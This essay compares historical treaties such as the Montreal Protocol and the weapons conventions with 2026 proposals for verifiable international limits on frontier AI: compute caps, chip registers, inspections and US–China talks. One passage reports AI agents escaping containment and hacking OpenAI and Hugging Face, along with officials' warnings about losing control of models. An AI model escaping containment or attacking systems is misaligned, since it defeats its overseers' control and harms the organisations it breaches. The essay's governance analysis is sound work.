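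Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to differences between the two industries. Chemical manufacturing was a mature business that governments already inspected, and it had few secrets left that would help a competitor. Biotechnology companies were still making discoveries and wanted to protect them. This explanation is plausible and fits what the American drug companies said in 2001, but it adds another factor to explain results that were already known. The ratings also depend on judgment. Airships, too, have a narrow military role and a wide civilian one, but Vaynman and Volpe class them as widely integrated, along with biotechnology and unlike chemicals.

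The desire to protect industrial secrets explains the failure to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 better than it explains their absence from the original 1972 treaty. A practical method of genetic engineering appeared only in 1973, and the United States approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982, so there was hardly a modern biotechnology industry to protect when delegates left inspections out. Soviet resistance to inspectors and the American view that biological weapons had little military value better explain that decision.

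The contrast between chemical and biological weapons therefore gives stronger support to the general idea that inspection exposes secrets than to the two scales. How much an inspector learns beyond the treaty's subject may matter more than how widely people use the technology. An inspector learns little else from a chemical test but may learn a great deal from a swab of a fermenter.

### Simple bans and graduated limits

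The wording of a rule also affects how easily states can keep it. The strategist Thomas Schelling, whom BlueDot Impact's collection quotes from a 2018 book by Paul Scharre, observed that a rule of "no gas" avoids the questions that "some gas" would raise about how much, where and against whom. Enemies who cannot negotiate can each guess that the other will settle on "no gas".

Scharre finds that complete bans have generally held better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Britain and Germany also tried at first to spare each other's cities, but they still allowed themselves to bomb military targets. Lamberth and Scharre recount that this restraint collapsed after German crews bombed central London by mistake in August 1940. They accept that the American and Soviet missile treaties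 are exceptions, because both sides largely managed to work within complicated limits. But those treaties needed only two parties and restricted what states built in peacetime, not what they used in war.

The ozone schedules, with their percentages, weightings and staggered dates, are a harder exception to explain because every state accepted them. Schelling was writing about enemies who had to guess each other's intentions during a war. Ozone officials met regularly, calculated the limits from production and trade figures, and could deal with a small excess without anyone retaliating. The percentages for CFCs also fell to zero, so the complicated rules ended in a nearly complete ban. The exemption for feedstocks is one of the treaty's main remaining weaknesses.

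The Soviet Union made biological weapons despite a total ban. Soldiers usually know when someone has used gas against them, but people outside a laboratory can't see what it is growing. The simplicity of a ban seems to help prevent the open use of a weapon more than its secret production.

### Too few cases, and mostly successful ones

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of six possible causes. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most six. The cases are also not independent, because one conference produced both the sea zones and the mining rules, and the United States played a large part in all six.

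Timing, rather than technology, might explain why the chemical treaty and the biological protocol had different outcomes. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. But negotiators worked on the biological protocol for half of the 1990s without finishing it. War on the Rocks also points out that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

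Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, suggests that political upheaval in a rival state can make its opponents less certain that it will cheat. They may then risk an agreement if it includes strong monitoring. This fits the Soviet Union's acceptance of chemical weapons inspections during the changes under Gorbachev. It fits the biological weapons treaty less well, since the superpowers were firm adversaries in 1972 and signed with almost no monitoring.

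Researchers can also explain a single outcome in different ways. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missiles in the early 1970s. Two studies co-written by Jane Vaynman give different reasons for this. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the missiles' move into silos, after which they no longer looked like space rockets on launch pads.

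A close comparison within one case can be more informative than a count across all six. The best example is the American review of 1969, which led the government to give up germ weapons but keep gas. The president, the period and the state of the Cold War were the same for both decisions, so they cannot explain the difference. The review is strong evidence about the role of military value, though only for one government.

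People also tend to remember these regimes because they produced treaties, which can make a common condition look like a cause. Suppose great powers backed 30 attempts at a treaty and 6 succeeded. Someone who studied only those 6 would find great-power support every time and miss the 24 attempts that failed despite it.

The talks on anti-satellite weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union held in three rounds between 1978 and 1989, are a real example. Both states recognised that an arms race in space could make war more likely. But a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. The Reagan administration concluded that inspections close enough to settle such questions would reveal too much about other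 military systems. The talks failed even though the two leading states shared an interest in limiting these weapons, and the failure supports both theories of inspection.

Vaynman and Volpe reduce the selection problem by including weapons that no treaty limits. They leave out technologies that are not weapons in themselves, such as semiconductors, reasoning that states had little to gain from limiting them and so never seriously considered it. Including these technologies would have appeared to confirm their theory, since most would have fallen into the dead zone. A list of failed negotiations also leaves out limits that nobody thought worth negotiating.

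## AI compared: do states and companies have reasons to agree?

Frontier AI would be much harder to give up than CFC sprays or germ weapons, because companies have staked their futures on it and American and Chinese officials treat leadership in it as a source of national power. Yet in 2026 some of the same companies and governments warned that AI could escape human control, and a few began to discuss limits.

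### How much harm governments expect

When states signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, chemists could explain step by step how CFCs destroy ozone, but they had measured little ozone loss outside Antarctica. AI, by contrast, has already caused some harm, but researchers do not agree on whether or how it would lead to a catastrophe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) argues for a treaty but accepts that experts disagree about how likely or how close a loss of human control is. Some of those experts think it could end in human extinction.

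The warnings became more specific in 2026. *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a newspaper column (Mahmood, 2026), reports that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It also reports attempts to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for research on biological weapons. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools had probably helped someone attack the country's welfare ministry.

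The heads of the government's AI Security Institute had also written to Burnham. Their letter, quoted in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), said there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Companies already use AI to build those systems, and Burnham told Parliament that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

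A government can partly protect itself from cyberattacks by improving its own defences, whatever other countries do. The risk of losing control of AI is a stronger reason for a treaty, because one country's restraint doesn't protect it from another country's mistake, but there is less direct evidence for this danger than for the others.

The more a government would give up under a treaty, the more evidence it needs that the danger is real. American estimates from 1988 put the benefits of the ozone controls at about 65 times their cost, even if the United States acted alone. Assuming the controls would have brought no benefit if the theory of ozone depletion was wrong, they were worth adopting as long as the theory had more than about a 1.5 per cent chance of being right. If the benefits had been only four times the cost, the government would have needed to be at least 25 per cent sure. Nobody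 has reliable figures for the benefits or costs of an AI treaty. Advocates think the possible loss without one is so large that even a small probability justifies it. Officials who expect AI to decide the balance of power think their country would also lose a great deal by holding back, so the same evidence persuades them less.

Scholefield and colleagues describe two ways to deal with this. Luca Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a trial of whether untrained people could make a biological weapon with an AI's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe. The 1977 US law on CFCs was a compromise between these positions, since regulators needed grounds to expect harm but did not have to prove it.

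Public opinion may also push governments to act. In an October 2026 survey, 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). But the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, helped publish the survey. People who oppose AI weapons may still be unwilling to wait longer for better AI products.

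### What restraint would cost, and who could profit

AI companies spend heavily before they earn money. Mahmood says that a leaked filing showed Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, and that its rivals are in the same position. These companies need better models to sell, so none wants to slow down alone. Even so, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and other leading companies called in September 2026 for slower development of frontier AI.

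Mahmood is suspicious of the companies' motives. The White House accord of 29 September provides for internal safety controls, an oversight team and outside audits, but it does not legally compel the signatories to act. Mahmood thinks it could become a cover for companies that want to cut unprofitable spending. That may be true, but a selfish motive would not make the companies' support worthless. DuPont publicly supported limits on its main CFCs when they were earning little.

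DuPont, however, could sell substitutes that did much the same job as CFCs, whereas a less capable AI model does less of what customers pay for. Companies could sell narrower systems for medicine or science, but many buyers want one model that can do almost anything. Leading companies might gain more from rules on testing, since they already employ people to test their models and a new competitor would have to hire its own. This gives them a reason to support audits, but much less reason to support a halt.

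Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which states and companies would give up less than under a ban. Companies could keep developing large models under supervision, and an international network of safety institutes could order a pause only if it found the risks unacceptable. But the institutes would most likely order a pause when a company had just built its most capable model, which is when the company would lose the most by stopping.

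### Military value

American officials saw little military use for germ weapons in 1969, but they talk about AI differently. In January 2026 the US defence secretary ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", in a memorandum that refers to "the AI arms race" as an established fact. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, so officials rely on figures from people who profit from them. The objection is fair, but governments act on how valuable they believe a weapon is. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

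Like germ weapons, AI is hard to control, and a model that does not reliably follow instructions endangers the side using it. If military planners came to share the AI Security Institute's doubts, they might value the most advanced systems less. They might also keep people in charge of weapons while continuing to develop the models as fast as possible.

So far the American and Chinese governments have done the latter. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As with the ban on germ weapons, both sides probably gave up little, since neither is likely to want a machine to start a war by itself. The agreement is also vague. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions"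 and then of "major military actions", and a drone that chooses its own target might fall under the first phrase but not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

### Few developers, many copies

Few companies develop frontier AI. In late November Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a single Saturday and planned to call OpenAI's a few days later. Most other leading developers are American or Chinese. The chip industry is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. An agreement on the most capable models would therefore involve far fewer companies than the chemical weapons treaty, which covers thousands of factories.

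But AI models are much easier to copy than chemical plants. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China is courting other countries with open-source AI. Rivals can also imitate a model whose weights are secret by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warns that adversaries can do this to the public models on which American military systems rely, without breaking into the Pentagon.

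Mahmood cites estimates that American companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, a limit that bound only American companies would protect the world from a new capability for about a year at most. Binding the leading Chinese developers too could extend that protection, because companies further behind would have less to copy.

### Chips as a threat

Export controls on chips somewhat resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. The United States restricts which AI chips China can buy. Bessent said the most advanced one available under licence was the H200, Nvidia's second-tier product. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new measures also cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

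A state could escape the ozone treaty's trade ban by joining the treaty or following the same rules, but China cannot escape the chip controls by limiting its AI. To see why this matters, suppose that unlimited AI development is worth 10 to a state if it can buy foreign chips and 4 if it must use its own. Development within a treaty's limits is worth 6 with foreign chips and 2 without them.

| Chip policy | Value of staying out | Value of joining |
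|---|---|---|
| No controls | 10 | 6 |
| Controls end if the state joins | 4 | 6 |
| Controls continue either way | 4 | 2 |

The state gains from joining only in the middle row. If its own chips improve enough that unlimited development without foreign chips is worth 7, it does better to stay out in that row too.

American governments have commercial and military reasons to withhold chips, which makes the threat to withhold them easy to believe. For the same reasons, China might doubt a promise to sell it chips once it had accepted limits. The threat may also weaken with time. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is building its own chip industry, though he thinks that industry is probably many years behind. Mahmood says China makes only about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States, and gets most of what it uses from smuggled or remotely accessed American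 chips. If those estimates are right, better enforcement could hurt China considerably. It would also give Chinese companies another reason to replace American suppliers.

### Promises to share the gains

Countries without frontier developers may want something in return for accepting limits. Under some proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, only an international laboratory could develop models above a certain size. This laboratory would resemble the Enterprise in the original seabed rules, except that the Enterprise was meant to work alongside private miners, while the laboratory would take over the most valuable part of the leading companies' business. Reagan's 1982 objections to sharing technology and being outvoted would apply more strongly.

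Companies already sell AI, and both superpowers expect a great deal from it, so they know better what they would be giving away than governments did with the seabed in 1970. A formula for dividing future AI profits would face the same trouble as the seabed rules, and probably sooner.

The ozone fund is a better precedent because it covered specific costs as they arose. Rich countries could pay for computing power, cyber defences or independent testing in poorer countries without agreeing on AI's eventual value. Burnham has offered other governments the AI Security Institute's expertise. This offer is useful but small, and a country that can already download a capable Chinese model for free may not consider it much of a reward.

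### The diplomacy of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September, shortly before Xi visited the White House. At the summit, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). According to the Chinese account, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI. The White House then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

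Before the November summit, Bessent said that the dialogue would also include sharing methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump gave no specific definition of the superintelligence they had discussed. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The Vienna Convention on ozone also began with shared research and no limits, but governments at the conference that adopted it set a deadline for a binding protocol. The two presidents have announced no deadline for a binding agreement on AI.

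Britain wants a broader agreement. It will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes to use the position to conclude a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers disclose risks and quickly report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
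- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these sets an upper limit on what companies may build, which should make them easier to accept. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's, American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable will probably still cause difficulty. Britain has put international agreement ahead of an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The United States did the opposite on ozone, regulating at home before the treaty.

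The United Nations has moved more slowly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue between governments. The panel could help governments agree on the evidence, as the ozone panels did. But it has no AI controls to review, and the dialogue cannot impose any.

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding to, have come closest to a binding treaty. They take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose most recent protocol dates from 2003. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to write a new protocol in 25 days of negotiations during 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30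 days over two years. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN committee to begin negotiations, five voted against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea) and nine abstained.

The convention's 128 parties then met in Geneva, where they had to decide by consensus. The talks broke down on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian, attributes this to Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. The parties settled for a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding.

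The majority could leave the Geneva talks and write its own treaty, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. That would set a rule for the states that joined but would not bind the United States or Russia. The talks dealt with how armies use AI, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not limit the general-purpose models that worry Burnham.

### The dispute over feasibility

In an August essay on AI and biological weapons, James Lewis says that calls for an agreement ignore political reality. He thinks nuclear agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis because American and Soviet leaders already feared the same thing. China worries about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing. It might also enter talks to slow the United States down. Lewis recalls that in conventional arms talks, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its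 own.

Lewis also thinks that each additional participant makes agreement harder, and he would keep the talks away from the United Nations. The law of the sea conference supports this view, although the ozone treaty grew from a small group of signatories to include every state. Lewis is less convincing when he argues that including companies as equals would turn negotiations into seminars. The chemical industry did not negotiate as an equal in the 1980s, but its help made factory inspections acceptable.

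Mahmood sets out another objection, that arms control works only between equals. If the leading country's AI scores 100 on some scale and its rival's scores 80, a cap of 80 makes the leader give up its lead. A freeze at current levels keeps the rival behind. A cap of 150 constrains neither side at first, but once the leader reaches it, the rival can catch up. Under any of the three, one side must accept a worse position than it hopes to win by competing. Mahmood notes that the main American and Soviet nuclear treaties set equal limits.

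One exception to the historical claim is a weaker country that accepts unequal terms because it expects to lose the competition. Japan agreed in 1922 to three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States, but gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has lasted much longer, although it recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other parties from having nuclear weapons. Unequal agreements are evidently possible, but the weaker side needs some other reason to stay, such as protection by an ally or fear that its neighbours will arm.

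According to Mahmood, some American policymakers want to use that exception. They would tighten chip controls until the United States was up to two years ahead, and then negotiate. China might settle early to avoid worse terms later. It might equally conclude that the United States wanted to make its lead permanent. The United States would also have less reason to bargain as its lead grew. While they waited, both countries would be building the systems that the agreement was supposed to limit.

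Advocates reply that losing control of AI would harm both the leader and its rival. Scholefield and colleagues argue that AI's dangers cross borders, and that competition could lead states to neglect safety unless they cooperate. The advocates' best evidence may come from China, where Mahmood reports that the country's spy chief has called AI a serious threat to Communist Party rule. A government that fears for its survival has a reason to limit AI regardless of American chips or promises. But it could also respond by controlling AI at home while still competing abroad.

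## AI compared: can limits be defined, checked and updated?

A treaty on frontier AI would have to state what it limits. The Montreal Protocol limited the tonnage of listed chemicals, while the biological and chemical weapons conventions ban biological agents and toxic chemicals held for hostile purposes. An AI treaty could limit the computing power used to train a model, what the finished model can do, or what people do with it.

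### Compute, capabilities or uses

Most proposals limit training compute. Developers can estimate it before they start, it comes from chips that only a few companies make, and models trained with more of it have usually been more capable, though this is only an observed pattern. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected from treaty proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, so their proponents evidently disagree about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

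A limit on capabilities would address the actual worry more directly, but developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, so they might exceed the limit before they realized it. Tests on finished models are also unreliable, because rewording a question can change the result substantially. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. Finke mentions possible limits on models that could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks on their own, but accepts that nobody has defined such abilities precisely enough to stop developers from working around the definition.

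A ban on harmful uses would resemble the general purpose criterion in the weapons treaties. Checking compliance would mean finding out what people ask models to do, since the same model on the same chips could help design a medicine or a poison.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose but uses lists of chemicals to decide where inspectors go. AI inspectors could use a compute threshold in the same way, to pick out the few training runs that deserve a closer look.

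### Three draft treaties

Miotti (2023) proposes a short treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Scholefield and colleagues also credit to Akash Wasil. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, published a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI much better than people at every mental task. The table also includes Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty.

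| | Compute cap, 2023 | MIRI draft, 2025 | Conditional treaty, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Models above 10²⁴ operations, and human-level AI of any size | Training above 10²⁴, and retraining older models above 10²³ | Nothing automatically |
| Supervised | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Everything above a compute threshold |
| In charge | An agency to be negotiated later | The United States and China, with a technical body | National AI safety institutes, which can order a pause |
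| Main borrowings | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, chemical treaty | Chemical and nuclear inspections, Soviet–American missile treaties | Audits in nuclear power and other risky industries |

A ban at 10²⁴ operations would be severe, since by MIRI's count between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. Miotti's text forbids possessing and using such models as well as developing them, so read literally, it would require their owners to switch them off. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, partly because developers have already published the weights of many of them. States have previously accepted limits below what they already had. The naval treaty of 1922, for example, made the great powers scrap dozens of ships.

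The MIRI draft also avoids a problem that inspectors faced in Sverdlovsk, where establishing a breach depended on knowing what the anthrax was for. The draft treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says the training was for.

The drafts differ most over who decides. Wasil and colleagues found that older agreements tend to reserve some seats for the countries with the most advanced technology and spread the others across regions. On the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, 13 of the 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear industries. MIRI's council would begin with two members, each able to veto any decision. These two lead in AI today, but every other party would have to follow rules it had no vote on. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's other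 version, from *If Anyone Builds It*, has a council of 15 that decides mostly by majority. Neither superpower could block a decision alone, which might be enough to keep both from joining.

The conditional treaty relies on institutes that mostly exist already. But Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get full access only to models from its own country. The American and Chinese governments would then each have to trust the other country's institute to report on that country's models. Those reports would be better than the unchecked declarations made under the biological weapons treaty, but not by much if the institutes answer to their governments.

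### Finding the chips

Under the MIRI draft, each party would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and the party would update it every 90 days. Owners would need permission to move chips. Governments could check the register against sales records, electricity use and satellite images.

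How well this works depends on the cluster's size. The table uses MIRI's assumption that chips run at half their theoretical speed, and its view of how easily others could find them. The last column uses 10²⁶ operations, the level at which 2023 US rules required developers to report a model.

| H100 chips | Rough cost in 2025 | Ease of finding | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
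| 16 | $0.5 million | Difficult | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | $3 million | Difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | Probably easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | $3 billion | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban in under two weeks. A government training a much larger model would need either several years or a cluster that others could probably see. Training at that scale is like building a chemical arsenal, because a militarily useful amount of chemical weapons is bulky. A finished model is more like a frozen culture of bacteria, because anyone who steals the weights can copy them, although running many copies also takes chips.

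AI inspectors could also start at the chip factories, an advantage that biological weapons inspectors lack. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory these chips need. But China is building its own supply chain, and inspectors would need access to that too.

Under the MIRI draft, a party that suspected a hidden data centre could ask for a challenge inspection, an idea taken from the chemical treaty but with faster access, within 24 hours. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it, whereas an AI inspection would need the approval of both the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, as the permanent members of the Security Council can under the biological treaty. In MIRI's other version, eight votes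 out of 15 would be enough to send inspectors.

The draft also caps such inspections at 20 a year in any one country. Numbers like this can decide a negotiation. In early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban differed mainly over how many inspections to allow each year (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). That summer the two governments banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, and left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. AI negotiators could similarly begin by restricting only clusters of more than 10,000 chips. That would be easier to check, but it would leave smaller clusters unrestricted, and better training methods make those more useful every year.

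### Seeing what the chips do

The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one, so inspectors would need to know how the chips are being used as well as where they are. They could measure a data centre's power use, or make its owner repeat part of a declared job to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between the chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables would prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

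*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another check. A recorder on the link between a data centre and the outside world turns all the traffic into short, time-stamped codes. The codes would change if the traffic changed, but nobody can work out the contents from them. An inspector can later ask the owner to show that the declared jobs would have produced the same codes. A match would be good evidence that the cluster did no undeclared work. Someone must still judge whether the declared work was legal, and the method cannot find undeclared data centres.

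These checks are at very different stages:

| Check | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Visits to known data centres | Possible now |
| Finding the largest data centres | Possible now |
| An international chip register | Possible in principle, but no treaty requires one |
| Fingerprinting traffic | Proposed |
| Secure monitoring built into chips | Needs research |
| Audits that can catch determined deception | Not yet feasible |

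*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. MIRI relies on a 2024 estimate that monitoring inside the chips would take two to five years to develop, and saw no significant progress in the following year or so. Until such chips are ready, MIRI would station inspectors at data centres or have owners switch the chips off. The White House accord of September also made a start on outside audits. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. No foreign government takes part in these arrangements, so they give China no assurance.

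Some lawyers and researchers are more optimistic. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, think verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. But a method that works technically may still fail for political reasons. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track and control chips, sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and the biological weapons protocol failed in 2001 largely because of such problems.

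Research is harder to check than hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants, reviews of training code and protection for whistleblowers, and says that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could escape notice.

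The MIRI draft therefore offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The older cases support this. Defectors exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme, and Wasil and colleagues report that an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, even though Iran was under IAEA inspection. They conclude that strong verification is essential, and contrast the nuclear and chemical inspectorates with the biological treaty, which has none. The Iranian case suggests that even a strong inspectorate needs informants to tell it where to look.

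### What inspectors would learn

For a supervised training run, the MIRI draft requires the developer to show all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run on site. They could not take storage devices away, but they could remember a clever method. American drug companies similarly feared that inspectors' swabs could give away their secrets. The technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments. That would reassure each government that nobody was hiding evidence from it, but it would give up the main benefit of an independent inspectorate, which can confirm that a state is complying without telling a rival how its technology works.

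MIRI's draft reduces the risk by limiting supervised runs to methods on an approved list, so the runs should contain few new secrets. Military data centres are a harder case. The draft gives them more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, as managed access does for sensitive sites under the chemical treaty, but a government that wanted to cheat would have an obvious reason to do it at those data centres.

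Compute limits look easier to check without exposing confidential information than limits on capabilities or uses. Power meters and traffic codes could be nearly as unintrusive as a chemical test, since they show roughly how much computing took place and reveal little about the model. A thorough test of capabilities may require access to the model's weights, and checking uses requires access to customers' requests.

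Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept more openness the more dangerous they think AI is. But perceived danger may not be enough, since the United States took germ weapons seriously and still refused the visits proposed in the 2001 protocol. A government that feared AI might likewise refuse inspections that exposed its secrets, so better monitoring technology could matter as much as greater fear of AI.

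### A cap that loosens by itself

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The MIRI draft cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. That estimate predates the models of 2026, and companies now use AI to speed up their own research, so the present rate may be higher.

If the threefold rate continued, a fixed cap of 10²⁴ operations would permit more capable models every year. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capabilities steady.

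| Years after the start | Compute once needed for what the fixed cap now permits | Cap needed to hold capabilities steady | Time for 16 H100s to reach that lower cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 times as much | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 5 | 243 times | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

After five years, a group with $500,000 worth of chips, which it would not be required to register, could exceed the lower cap in a long weekend. The parties would have to register smaller and smaller clusters, and might eventually have to monitor home computers. MIRI considers such monitoring morally undesirable even if it is possible.

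This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. If the restrictions slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, a fixed cap would loosen about eightfold in five years instead of 243-fold. But the cap, which is the easiest rule in the draft to verify, would then depend on the research ban, which inspectors would find hardest to check. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

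### Could adjustments keep up?

The ozone treaty's adjustments, which need no new ratification, are the obvious model. Suppose the parties to an AI treaty met once a year and each adjustment took effect six months later, as under the Montreal Protocol. If an advance became known just after one meeting, an adjustment in response would take effect 18 months later. At the threefold annual rate, the cap would loosen about fivefold in that time. The change that added the Novichok agents to the chemical treaty took effect 27 months after the attack in Salisbury, and an AI cap would loosen nearly twelvefold over a delay of that length.

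Miotti proposes that the parties review the cap at least once a year. MIRI would let the head of the technical body lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Wasil and colleagues stress that agreements must adapt to new technology. One of their cases is the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group that works by consensus, so a single member can veto changes. Other governments have accused Russia of blocking updates to its control lists.

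Negotiators could avoid some of these votes by making the cap fall automatically. The Montreal Protocol's final cut in CFCs was to take effect unless a large majority voted to stop it. An AI cap could fall by two-thirds each year on the same terms, so a state that wanted looser limits would have to win over a large majority. The rate would be a guess, and political resistance would probably grow. Cuts in CFCs became easier as substitutes improved, but each cut in an AI cap would extend the limits to smaller companies and universities, which would have no substitute.

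Governments would also need time to agree on the treaty in the first place.

| Treaty | First talks | Entry into force | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | January 1989 | 2 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | March 1975 | 7 years |
| Law of the sea convention | December 1973 | November 1994 | 21 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | April 1997 | 29 years |

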